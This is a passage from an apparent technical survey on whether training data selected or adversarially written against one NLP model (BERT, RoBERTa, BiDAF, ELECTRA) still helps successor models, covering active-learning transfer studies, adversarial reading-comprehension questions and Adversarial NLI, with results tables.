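Two variations support matching the labelling model to the acquisition model. ELECTRA's performance fell when DistilBERT did the labelling, probably because DistilBERT's labels were less accurate. When ELECTRA did the labelling after training on DistilBERT's selections, the gap did not close completely, even though ELECTRA is a strong model.

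Part of the benefit may come from the much larger number of training examples. The convolutional network gained far more from the remedy than from choosing its own data, which suggests that BERT's pseudo-labels gave it information that a few thousand human labels could not. The ablations did not include pseudo-labels from a BERT model trained on a random sample, a comparison that would have shown how much of the improvement depended on active learning.

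A team that upgrades years later can use this remedy only if it kept the unlabelled pool. The old labelling model may also be much weaker than its successor. Tsvigun and colleagues warn that in that case training directly on the human labels may work better, and they recommend comparing the two approaches on held-out data.

### Seventy-two changes of model

*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, by Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), compared foreign data with a random sample. They paired BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA in every combination on four classification datasets: the subjectivity and TREC datasets that Lowell and colleagues had used, 20,000 articles from AG News, and CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Each run added 50 labels per round until it had 1,500, and they repeated every combination with 20 starting sets.

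They used three methods to choose texts. Entropy uses the uncertainty score from the earlier experiments. Core-set picks texts that best cover the space of the model's internal representations, regardless of uncertainty. BADGE combines uncertainty and coverage by picking texts that the model is uncertain about for different reasons.

For each combination, they tested whether the area under the F1 learning curve differed significantly between active learning and random sampling. The table counts the combinations in which active learning was significantly better than random sampling, not significantly different, and significantly worse, in that order. The last two columns leave out the first 500 labels collected by active learning.

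| Method | Native data, whole curve | Foreign data, whole curve | Native data, later part | Foreign data, later part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 7 / 4 / 1 | 10 / 3 / 11 | 11 / 1 / 0 | 19 / 2 / 3 |
| Core-set | 7 / 4 / 1 | 10 / 10 / 4 | 11 / 0 / 1 | 16 / 6 / 2 |
| BADGE | 11 / 1 / 0 | 20 / 2 / 2 | 11 / 1 / 0 | 21 / 3 / 0 |
| All | 25 / 9 / 2 | 40 / 15 / 17 | 33 / 2 / 1 | 56 / 11 / 5 |

Jelenić and colleagues found that foreign data beat random data in 56% of cases over the whole learning curve and 78% in its later part. Native data did so in 69% and 92%. Both rates for foreign data are much higher than the 37.5% that Lowell and colleagues found, even though Jelenić and colleagues counted only significant wins. On the subjectivity dataset, where successor models in Lowell and colleagues' experiments had lost most of the gain, all 18 transfers were positive.

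Changing models still hurt performance, most visibly with entropy and few labels. Entropy was significantly worse than random sampling in one of 12 cases when the model trained on data it had selected itself, and in 11 of 24 when it trained on data another model had selected. With BADGE, changing models did almost no harm. The "no significant risk" conclusion therefore holds better for datasets with more than 500 labels, or those collected with BADGE, than for small datasets collected with entropy.

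### Measuring how differently two models choose

Jelenić and colleagues suspected that transfer works when the acquisition model asks for similar texts, in a similar order, to those the successor would have requested. Their measure, acquisition sequence mismatch (ASM), compares the two models' batches round by round:

ASM = (1/T) Σ (1/n) min Σ d(a, b)

Here T is the number of rounds and n is the number of texts in a batch. The inner sum adds the distances d between paired texts, one from each model's batch, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. The distance is the cosine distance between the texts' averaged word vectors, so texts on the same subject count as close even if their wording differs. The vectors come from GloVe, a separate set of pretrained word vectors, to avoid favouring either model.

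Suppose that models A and B each choose two texts per round for two rounds. In round 1, the distances between their texts are:

| | B's first text | B's second text |
|---|---|---|
| A's first text | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A's second text | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Pairing the texts in the order listed gives 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, and the other pairing gives 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The ASM uses the smaller sum, which averages 0.15/2 = 0.075 per text. If the best pairing in round 2 averages 0.125, the ASM is (0.075 + 0.125)/2 = 0.10.

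The ASM depends on the order of the rounds. If A chose two sports articles in round 1 and two business articles in round 2, and B chose the same four articles with the rounds reversed, the ASM would be high even though the final datasets were identical. Jelenić and colleagues therefore also compared the complete datasets.

ASM predicted transfer only weakly. Higher mismatch went with a smaller gain over random sampling on all four datasets, with rank correlations of −0.11 (subjectivity), −0.19 (CoLA), −0.27 (AG News) and −0.38 (TREC). Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in ranks. The correlation for subjectivity may be weak partly because every transfer on that dataset succeeded. Tomanek and Morik had found no reliable link between model similarity and reuse, so a weak but consistent link is some progress. But like Baldridge and Osborne's similarity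 measure, ASM is of little use for planning, because computing it requires the successor model.

The choice of method had a significant effect on ASM, while the choice of model pair did not. BADGE gave the lowest mismatch and core-set the highest. With entropy, the two models' early batches differed, but their final datasets were more similar than with either other method, which fits entropy's late recovery in the transfer results. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BADGE samples along the whole boundary between the labels in every round, whereas entropy samples one uncertain region at a time. Two models could then select from these regions in a different order and still end up with similar data. Core-set depends on the model's internal representations, which they think vary more between models than the boundary does.

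But methods with a higher mismatch did not always transfer worse. Core-set had a higher mismatch than entropy, yet its foreign data was worse than random over the whole curve in four cases, compared with 11 for entropy. Models can evidently choose different texts that are about equally useful.

*Feature Alignment* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2024) shows why some differences matter more than others. The study used a small classifier to choose ImageNet photographs for a larger network, then replaced some of them with ones that the larger network was uncertain about. Adding photographs that the classifier had confidently labelled correctly improved the larger network. Adding photographs that the classifier had labelled wrongly had no effect or made the larger network worse, probably because many were too hard to learn from.

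Wen and colleagues also removed most of the loss without changing the data, by training only the network's final layer first and then the whole network. With this method, the small classifier's selections worked almost as well as the network's own. The loss from changing models therefore depends partly on how the team trains the successor, and comparing the selected examples cannot show this effect.

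### Why the two groups reached different conclusions

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement. Suppose ELECTRA scored 90.2 on CoNLL-2003 when trained on DistilBERT's selections. Against the *ALToolbox* averages, that would be 0.55 points below native data, a loss by Tsvigun and colleagues' standard, but 0.48 points above random data, a success by Jelenić and colleagues' standard. DistilBERT's selections would keep 47% of native data's gain over random data.

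The acquisition method probably matters too. Tsvigun and colleagues tested changes of model only with uncertainty-based scores, and entropy, the closest equivalent in the other study, transferred worst over the whole curve. On AG News, Tsvigun and colleagues found an even larger drop in most rounds with a score based on how far a text's internal representation lies from those of the training examples. This fits the suggestion that representations differ more between models than boundaries do. Both studies also suggest that the choice of successor matters. ELECTRA was the successor in Tsvigun and colleagues' clearest losses and in nine of the 17 negative transfers in the other study.

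The difference in tasks explains less of the disagreement between the two studies. Tsvigun and colleagues paired full-size BERT with ELECTRA only on named entity recognition, while Jelenić and colleagues tested only classification. But both studies included the classification dataset AG News, and Tsvigun and colleagues found losses there too.

How batch size affects transfer between models remains an open question, since neither Tsvigun and colleagues nor Jelenić and colleagues varied it while changing models. On AG News, Tsvigun and colleagues added 1,200 labels per round, so after one round they already had more labels than Jelenić and colleagues collected in total. *ALToolbox* did vary batch size, but with the same model selecting the data and training on it. RoBERTa's average accuracy with entropy was 85.6% at 10 labels per round, no better than the 85.7% from random sampling. At 100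 per round, it was 91.2%, compared with 89.7% from random sampling. Larger batches also meant more labels overall, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. The results do suggest that entropy needs a fair number of labels before it helps even the model that selected the data.

### Later tests

Vysogorets and Gopal (2024) ran the closest later test of a model upgrade in *Towards Efficient Active Learning in NLP via Pretrained Representations*. They computed BERT's representation of each text once and retrained only a logistic regression on these representations in every round. On QNLI, a question-answering dataset, BERT then reached 79.1% with 2,000 selected labels, compared with 79.6% when they fine-tuned all of BERT in every round. Total computing time fell from about 27 hours to two.

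They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on data selected with BERT's representations, using two sentiment datasets, and reported that the data transferred successfully. This supports Jelenić and colleagues' result for the same change from BERT to RoBERTa, in which data selected with BERT beat random data in 11 of 12 cases in the later part of the learning curve. Performance again depended on the selection method. With this shortcut, core-set did worse than random sampling in nearly every case, even when BERT was also the final model.

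Bayer and Reuter (2024), in *ActiveLLM*, tested a much larger gap between the model that selects the data and the model trained on it. They showed GPT-4 200 unlabelled texts, asked it to pick 32 for annotation, and fine-tuned BERT on those 32. On a sentiment dataset, BERT's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 56.0% for a random sample, but they used only one random sample, which may have been unlucky. On Twitter posts about cybersecurity threats, GPT-4 chose from 300 texts, and F1 rose from 67.8 to 72.1, averaged over five reshuffled versions of the dataset.

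GPT-4 had no access to its own output probabilities here, so its choices probably reflected the variety and difficulty of the texts more than its own uncertainty. This may be why they suited a model as different as BERT. When Bayer and Reuter kept labeling more of the sentiment dataset, however, random sampling mostly caught up after about 100 labels.

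## Reading-comprehension questions written to beat three successive models

An active learner can only choose among existing texts, while people who write examples to fool a model can look for its weaknesses directly, so their data could plausibly depend on that model even more. Bartolo and colleagues tested this by collecting a separate dataset against each of three increasingly strong models: BiDAF (an older recurrent network), BERT, and RoBERTa. They then trained all three models on all three datasets.

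### Collecting the questions

All three adversaries learned the task from SQuAD (2016), a set of about 88,000 training questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages with no model involved. On SQuAD's validation questions, BiDAF scored 77.5, BERT 90.3 and RoBERTa 93.6. These are F1 scores, which in reading comprehension measure how many words the model's answer shares with a person's answer:

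F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the fraction of the model's words that appear in the person's answer, and recall is the fraction of the person's words that appear in the model's.

A crowdworker read a SQuAD passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The adversary model then answered the question. If its F1 was above 40%, the model won and the worker had to try again. Otherwise the question went into the dataset. Suppose the worker highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City". Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 80% and the model wins. The low threshold prevented workers from winning on small differences in where an answer starts or ends.

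For one passage, the worker asked whether Warsaw is closer to the Baltic Sea or to Berlin. The passage gives the city's distance from several places, including the sea (about 260 km) and Berlin (523 km), but never compares these two.

Workers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their attempts, BERT with 47.1% and RoBERTa with 44.0%. For each adversary, Bartolo and colleagues collected 10,000 training questions, 1,000 validation questions and 1,000 test questions. Three other people answered each validation and test question, and a question stayed only if at least one of them gave a matching answer. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed, compared with 85% for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa. The training questions were not checked this way, so the training sets from stronger adversaries probably contain more faulty questions.

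### How much depended on one trained copy

The reseeding result for BERT also held for BiDAF and RoBERTa. Each original adversary scored 0% on its own dataset by construction, while ten copies retrained with other random seeds got some of the questions right. The last column of the table shows how SQuAD-trained models of the same type scored on ordinary SQuAD questions.

| Model | Exact match, original copy | Exact match, retrained copies | Exact match on ordinary questions |
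|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0% | 11.6% | 56.7% |
| BERT | 0% | 18.9% | 74.8% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | 16.1% | 73.2% |

Retraining with a new seed therefore recovered between a fifth and a quarter of the model's score on ordinary questions. The figure for BERT is the least certain, because ten more BERT copies trained on SQuAD in another experiment in the same paper averaged 24.4% on the same questions, a larger difference than seeds alone would usually produce.

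Most of the remaining difficulty was not specific to the adversary's architecture either. After training on SQuAD, BERT correctly answered 17.3% of the questions written to beat RoBERTa, about the same share as the retrained copies of RoBERTa. The questions that had beaten BiDAF were easier for other models, with BERT answering 46.4% of them correctly and RoBERTa 48.9%.

The questions also stayed hard for later models. In *UnifiedQA-v2*, Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022) trained T5, which generates answers word by word, on 20 other question-answering datasets. Their largest version, with 11 billion parameters, had an F1 of 69.8 on the questions written against BiDAF, 53.6 on those written against BERT and 45.5 on those written against RoBERTa. The order of difficulty was the same at all five model sizes, and the gaps were similar. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models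 of up to 405 billion parameters scored substantially lower on adversarial question-answering sets, including one from Dynabench, than on ordinary SQuAD.

### Training on another model's questions

To measure training transfer, Bartolo and colleagues trained each successor on 10,000 questions at a time. The baseline was 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows F1 scores for RoBERTa as the successor, averaged over ten runs.

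| Training questions | Ordinary test questions | Test questions that beat BiDAF | Test questions that beat BERT | Test questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written to beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

On questions that had beaten RoBERTa, native data raised the score by 18.9 points, from 22.1 to 41.0. The data collected with BiDAF raised it by 17.8 points, so RoBERTa kept

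(39.9 − 22.1) / (41.0 − 22.1) = 17.8 / 18.9 = 94%

of the gain. With BERT's data it kept 88%.

These shares are much steadier than those from active learning, where the native gain was often below one point. The scores still varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 1.2 points for native data and 1.8 for BiDAF's. If seeds were the only source of error, the true share for BiDAF's data would be between about 87% and 101%. The experiment therefore does not establish that changing models reduced the gain on this test.

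The test also favoured native data, because workers wrote both the native training questions and the test questions to beat the same copy of RoBERTa. On the questions that had beaten BERT, RoBERTa's gain from the data collected against BiDAF was 113% of its gain from its own data. BERT did not depend on native data any more than RoBERTa did. On the same questions, BERT scored 27.3 after ordinary training, 47.9 with its own data and 48.8 with BiDAF's, so its gain from BiDAF's data was 104% of its gain from its own.

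The same group later reused the datasets in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021). They trained a text generator on each set of questions, had it write about 87,600 new ones, and trained RoBERTa on those. On the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored

- 22.3 when the generator had learned from ordinary questions
- 32.5 when it had learned from BiDAF's
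- 29.5 when it had learned from BERT's
- 32.0 when it had learned from RoBERTa's.

BiDAF's data again did as well as native data. This does not independently replicate the earlier result, because the generators learned from the same human-written questions. A second round of collection against BiDAF could have turned out differently.

### Why the questions helped other models

A likely reason for the strong transfer is that all three adversaries had learned from SQuAD and shared its gaps. Bartolo and colleagues read 100 questions from each dataset and found that the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and between 2.0 and 2.2 in the adversarial sets. A model trained on SQuAD can do well by looking for matching words.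 To beat any of the three adversaries, workers had to write questions for which this failed, and those questions should be useful for training any successor that also relies on matching words.

Results on simple template questions are consistent with this explanation. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness* reports that RoBERTa failed 85.9% of questions with a negation, such as "Who is not an advisor?", when trained only on SQuAD, and 0.3% when also trained on all three adversarial sets. Handling negation is useful whichever model the workers were trying to fool. RoBERTa's average failure rate over all the skills tested fell from 34.3% to 22.4%.

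The datasets did differ in ways that reflected their adversaries. Comparisons like the one about Warsaw made up 11% of the sampled questions written against BiDAF, but only 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa. BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons, so workers used them more. This weakness made the BiDAF data more useful for DROP, another reading-comprehension dataset, in which 60% of sampled questions were comparisons. RoBERTa scored 55.4 on DROP when trained on the questions written against BiDAF, 52.6 with those written against BERT and 51.2 with those written against RoBERTa itself. However, DROP is not a neutral test, because it was also collected using BiDAF as an adversary.

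Some of the gain may not come from the adversary. Bartolo and colleagues screened their workers before collection and, in the adversarial interface, told them to avoid words from the passage and to ask hard questions. The baseline came from an older project with different workers. A fairer comparison would have the same pool of workers write questions with and without an adversary.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, ran such a comparison. They assigned workers at random and collected 2,000 questions under each condition, using ELECTRA as both the adversary and the successor. In the adversarial condition, workers earned a bonus for each valid question that fooled the model, but the dataset also kept valid questions that did not. The resulting F1 scores were:

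| Test questions | Trained on questions written without an adversary | Trained on questions written with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Beat BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Beat BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |

Only 1.9% of the questions in the adversarial condition fooled ELECTRA, fewer than 40 of the 2,000. So few questions are unlikely to account for gains of six to ten points. Most of the benefit probably came from questions that ELECTRA could already answer, but that people wrote differently because they were trying to beat a model. If so, trying to beat a model matters more than the choice of model, and that would explain why data collected against BiDAF is useful for training RoBERTa.

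The two conditions also differed in their instructions and bonus, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing a model's answers. The benefit may not extend to every kind of test, since Kaushik and colleagues (2021) found in a larger randomised study that training on adversarial data does not reliably help on ordinary questions.

### Where the data failed to help

BiDAF could not learn from any of the three adversarial sets alone, including the one written to beat it. On questions from that set, it scored 15.7 after training on ordinary questions and 11.6 after training on the set's own training questions. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 54.3 to about 20 when it was trained on any one of the adversarial sets instead.

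Limited capacity is only part of the reason. Bartolo and colleagues also trained BiDAF on all of SQuAD plus adversarial questions. Adding questions that had beaten BiDAF raised its score on such questions from 21.3 to 24.4, and adding questions that had beaten RoBERTa raised BiDAF's score on those from 16.8 to 25.0. For a model without pretraining, 10,000 unusual questions are probably a poor basis for learning reading comprehension, but BiDAF could learn a little from them once it had learned the basics from SQuAD.

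For the pretrained successors, the main drawback of training on adversarial data was lower scores on ordinary questions, and the drop grew with the strength of the adversary. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on ordinary SQuAD questions after ordinary training, but 80.0 after training on questions written to beat BiDAF, 75.1 on those written to beat BERT and 72.1 on those written to beat RoBERTa itself. The adversarial sets ranked the same way on NaturalQuestions, whose creators used no adversary. There, RoBERTa scored higher after training on the BiDAF set (66.9) than on SQuAD (62.8), but slightly lower after training on the RoBERTa set (61.6).

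Bartolo and colleagues think that stronger adversaries lead workers to write questions less like the ones people normally write. They also think BERT and RoBERTa may be unable to learn well from questions designed to beat them, in which case a stronger successor might learn more from the same data. The larger share of faulty questions could also contribute. The loss disappeared when they combined the adversarial data with all of SQuAD. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on ordinary questions, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone.

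Some dependence on the model family survived even when the successors trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets together:

| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Beat BiDAF | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| Beat BERT | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 54.2 | 52.7 |

BERT and RoBERTa each scored lower than the other on the questions written to beat it, and Bartolo and colleagues suggest that each class of model has its own weaknesses. The evidence is stronger for RoBERTa than for BERT. BERT trailed RoBERTa by 2.9 points on the questions written to beat BERT, but it also trailed by 3.1 points on those written to beat BiDAF, so RoBERTa may simply be better at hard questions. That cannot explain why RoBERTa trailed BERT by 1.5 points on the questions written to beat RoBERTa.

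The data's benefit to a model newer than all three adversaries is less clear. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues compared training on SQuAD alone with training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets. They tested the models on AddSent, a set of SQuAD questions whose passages contain an added distracting sentence. The adversarial data raised BERT's score by 6.4 points, from 73.7 to 80.1, but RoBERTa's by only 1.0 and ELECTRA's by 1.1. The benefit may shrink as pretraining improves, although RoBERTa and ELECTRA already scored above 82 and had less room to gain. On the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, ELECTRA scored 58.0 after training on all the data, about five points more than RoBERTa. However, that experiment did not include an ELECTRA model trained without the adversarial questions, so the data's contribution is unknown.

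A model that scored much higher on stored adversarial questions was also only slightly harder to fool with new ones. Adding the adversarial sets to RoBERTa's SQuAD training data doubled its F1 on the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, from 26.4 to 53.1. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness* then had new workers write questions against both versions. On average, workers fooled the SQuAD-only version 20.7% of the time and the adversarially trained version 17.6% of the time. With only 33 and 40 workers, even this difference could be partly chance. Some of the large gains on stored questions may therefore come from learning the style of these particular datasets.

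But the reverse also happened when RoBERTa was trained further on synthetic questions. It gained less than five F1 points on the stored sets, while the rate at which workers fooled it fell to 8.8%. Scores on the stored questions can therefore overstate or understate how well a model handles new ones.

### Choosing the adversary

Kiela and colleagues advise teams to collect data with the "best available model(s)", preferably models with varied strengths, because that data will probably be useful to future models too. They expect the best choice to depend on the task and the model. The results from the three adversaries partly test this advice.

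The advice was wrong when the successor trained on adversarial questions alone. BERT and RoBERTa were each trained separately on the three adversarial training sets and scored on six test sets, which gives 12 comparisons. Training on the questions written to beat BiDAF gave the highest F1 in 11 of them. The exception was RoBERTa tested on questions that had beaten RoBERTa, where training on questions of that same kind gave an F1 1.1 points higher.

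The ranking mostly reversed when Bartolo and colleagues added each set to the whole of SQuAD. RoBERTa's F1 scores were then:

| Training data | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD and BiDAF's questions | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| SQuAD and BERT's questions | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
| SQuAD and RoBERTa's questions | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |

On the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, 82% of the gain (15.7 of 19.2 points) was kept with BiDAF's data, down from 94%. BiDAF's data was also the least useful of the three datasets for BERT on every adversarial test set.

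Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the questions written to beat RoBERTa overfits to their particular content, and that a large number of ordinary questions counteracts this. Another possibility is that the RoBERTa questions don't teach the basics of the task well. The questions written to beat BiDAF are closer to ordinary data, so a model could learn some of the basics from them as well as the harder skills. A model also trained on SQuAD could learn the basics there. It would then need the adversarial questions only for the harder skills, and questions written to beat a stronger model would teach more of those.

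Training on SQuAD as well is more realistic, because a team usually has ordinary data already. Kiela and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds. Their advice holds in that setting, but the choice of adversary matters much less than the decision to use one. Switching from questions written to beat BiDAF to questions written to beat RoBERTa raised RoBERTa's score by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Adding even the BiDAF questions to SQuAD had already raised it by about 14 and 16 points on the two harder test sets.

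Questions also take longer to collect against a stronger adversary. Workers averaged 686 seconds for a batch of up to five questions against RoBERTa, compared with 552 seconds against BiDAF. In the time needed to collect 10,000 questions against RoBERTa, a team could collect roughly 12,400 against BiDAF. The extra questions would probably not close the gap. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness*, increasing the number of adversarial training questions from 8,000 to 10,000 raised RoBERTa's F1 by only 0.5 points.

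Collecting questions becomes impractically slow when people can rarely fool the adversary. In *Models in the Loop*, workers needed about 81 minutes for each valid question that fooled ELECTRA, so 10,000 such questions would take about 13,500 hours. A team with a strong adversary may therefore have to keep valid questions that the model answers correctly, and the ELECTRA experiment suggests that these are still useful.

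The recommendation to use varied models is harder to test with these data. When RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, it scored 52.7 on the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, compared with 45.9 when it trained on SQuAD and only the RoBERTa set. But the combined sets had 30,000 adversarial questions instead of 10,000. Bartolo and colleagues did not train a model on 10,000 questions drawn from all three sets, which would have separated the effect of variety from that of quantity.

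## Adversarial NLI: three rounds against BERT and RoBERTa

The reading-comprehension adversaries were all trained on the same ordinary questions. For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues instead used dynamic collection, retraining the adversary after each round, and switched from BERT to RoBERTa after round 1. The dataset therefore shows how each model handles examples written against the other.

### Collecting the three rounds

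Writers had up to five attempts per passage and label in round 1, and up to ten in later rounds. The adversaries were trained on SNLI and MNLI, two ordinary natural language inference datasets with 943,000 training examples in total. The RoBERTa adversaries were also trained on FEVER, a set of claims paired with evidence.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | BERT | RoBERTa copies | RoBERTa copies |
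| Adversary's training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | The same plus round 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others |
| Examples that fooled the adversary and passed checking | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The test sets contain only confirmed failures, which are examples that fooled the adversary and passed checking. The training sets also contain attempts that the adversary answered correctly, which nobody checked. The reported error rates imply that these unchecked attempts make up at least five in six training examples and confirmed failures make up 6 or 7%.

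The confirmed failures were much more useful for training than an equal number of unchecked examples. In the later rounds, training on unchecked examples left accuracy at about chance. This seems to conflict with the ELECTRA experiment, in which most of the benefit probably came from questions that the adversary could answer. The results may differ because people had checked those questions.

### Errors that BERT and RoBERTa shared

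The table shows accuracy on the three test sets as the models trained on more rounds. Guessing would score 33%. Bold marks an adversary's score on the round that people wrote against it.

| Model | Adversarial training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | **0.0** | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | None | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| BERT | Round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| RoBERTa | Round 1 | 68.7 | **19.3** | 22.0 |
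| BERT | Rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa | Rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | **20.4** |
| BERT | All | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa | All | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet | All | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

The training data for every model also included SNLI and MNLI. The last three rows and RoBERTa's two middle rows add FEVER, and adding it changed RoBERTa's scores on rounds 2 and 3 by about a point or less.

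RoBERTa trained only on ordinary data misclassified 52% of the examples that BERT had misclassified, compared with about 9% of MNLI examples. Some of that difference comes from the longer passages in Adversarial NLI, but measuring how much would require examples written about the same passages without a model, and no such set exists.

The BERT model in the first row was the adversary only in round 1. Its scores on rounds 2 and 3 are about three standard errors below chance. If the examples were merely too hard for BERT, it would score around 33%, so wording that fooled RoBERTa must often have led BERT to a wrong answer too.

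The RoBERTa models that people wrote against scored 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, about nine points below BERT. Part of this gap is specific to those copies, as with the reseeded copies in reading comprehension. A RoBERTa trained only on ordinary data, which nobody wrote against, scored 25.4% and 22.1%. That is still 3.5 and 6.7 points below the BERT with the same training data, although RoBERTa was about four points better on MNLI. The round 2 gap could be chance, but the round 3 gap is too large for that.

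### Models trained on all three rounds

XLNet, which has a different architecture from BERT and RoBERTa, was never an adversary. After training on all the data, it scored 1.8 points higher than RoBERTa on round 2 and 3.9 points higher on round 3. With about 1,000 test examples per round, the round 2 difference is well within sampling error and the round 3 difference is borderline. However, XLNet scored 6.2 points lower than RoBERTa on round 1 and about one point lower on SNLI and MNLI.

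RoBERTa led BERT by five points on MNLI. Its lead was 16 points on round 1, which was collected against BERT, but less than one point on rounds 2 and 3.

A larger comparison comes from Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. In the version published in 2022, Williams and colleagues tested five models that had trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds. These are their accuracies on the development sets, which contain the same kind of confirmed failures as the test sets:

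| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74 | 51 | 46 |
| BART | 74 | 52 | 50 |
| XLNet | 74 | 52 | 51 |
| ELECTRA | 67 | 54 | 55 |
| ALBERT | 76 | 57 | 57 |

RoBERTa was the weakest of the five models on both rounds written against it, but not on round 1. ELECTRA was seven points behind RoBERTa on round 1 and nine points ahead on round 3. A general difference in quality between the two models cannot explain that reversal, so the later rounds are harder for RoBERTa's family in particular. This extra difficulty is modest compared with the difficulty that the models share, since even ALBERT, the best of them, missed 43% of round 3.

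Nie and colleagues suggest that the models' different weaknesses may depend on whether their pretraining data contained the relevant information. Architecture alone cannot be the cause, because RoBERTa keeps BERT's design and still lost its lead on the later rounds. But RoBERTa's developers changed both the text and the training procedure, and these results cannot separate their effects. If gaps in the text are responsible, a new architecture pretrained on the same text would have the same weaknesses, and data collected against the old model would stay useful for it. Separating the causes would require pretraining the same network on different collections of text and writing examples against one of the resulting models.

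### How much of the gain comes from better inference

Each added round also makes the training set larger, so Nie and colleagues ran a comparison at equal size. They replaced about 163,000 of RoBERTa's 943,000 ordinary training examples with the adversarial ones. Development accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on round 1, from 24.8% to 42.4% on round 2 and from 31.1% to 40.5% on round 3. Scores on SNLI and MNLI changed by at most 0.1 points.

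The adversarial examples therefore helped more than the same number of ordinary ones. However, the experiment provides little evidence about transfer, because RoBERTa was the only successor tested and about 90% of the adversarial data was collected against it. In another comparison using equal amounts of data, data from later rounds helped more than data from round 1. Nie and colleagues attribute this to higher quality, but the later data was also collected against RoBERTa.

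BERT's results provide better evidence that data written against a different model helps. When Nie and colleagues added the round 2 examples, which people had written against RoBERTa, to the training data, BERT's score on the round 1 test examples, which had fooled BERT, rose from 44.2% to 57.3%. However, the round 2 training set was more than twice as large as round 1's, and nobody collected a second set of that size against BERT, so we can't calculate what share of the gain from such a set the RoBERTa examples achieved.

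Some of the improvement does not require reading the passage. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model with only the hypotheses as input, and it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. The full model scored 24 points higher on round 1, but only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher on rounds 2 and 3. They conclude that the later test sets are too hard for the full model to do better. They argue that the training data is sound, because a RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI scored about 86% on MNLI.

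Even so, much of RoBERTa's gain on the later rounds could come from patterns in how writers phrase each kind of hypothesis. These patterns would transfer easily to any successor without making it better at inference. They could also narrow the differences between models on these rounds, because every model could score in the mid-40s from phrasing alone. Phrasing is less likely to explain ALBERT's results. In the test scores Nie and colleagues published with the dataset, ALBERT reached 58.6% on round 2 and 53.4% on round 3, at least ten points above the hypothesis-only RoBERTa.

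Part of the gain also depended on which writers' examples the models had trained on. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers' examples for testing, so that no model could learn those writers' habits. Before adversarial training, RoBERTa scored 31.4% on the reserved examples and 31.1% on the whole test set. Afterwards it scored 49.7% and 53.7%. BERT and XLNet showed gaps of five and three points after training. The gap was absent before training, which suggests that all three models had picked up some habits of the writers they trained on, though Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible.

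### Which inferences fooled which model

To find out what the writers had exploited, a linguist working with Williams and colleagues labelled all 3,200 development examples by the inferences a person would need to reach the answer. An example could belong to several of the five main groups:

- numbers, such as dates, ages and counting
- basic inferences, such as negation, comparison and synonyms
- references, such as working out whom a pronoun means
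- tricky inferences, which depend on sentence structure, implied meaning or wordplay
- reasoning from outside facts or from what is plausible.

BERT could fail on very simple dates. When a round 1 passage gave a sports shooter's date of birth as 23 May 1978, BERT did not infer that she was born on May 23rd. A round 3 passage said that a man gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. RoBERTa predicted entailment for the hypothesis that he gave some of it, but the writer and both checkers considered it a contradiction.

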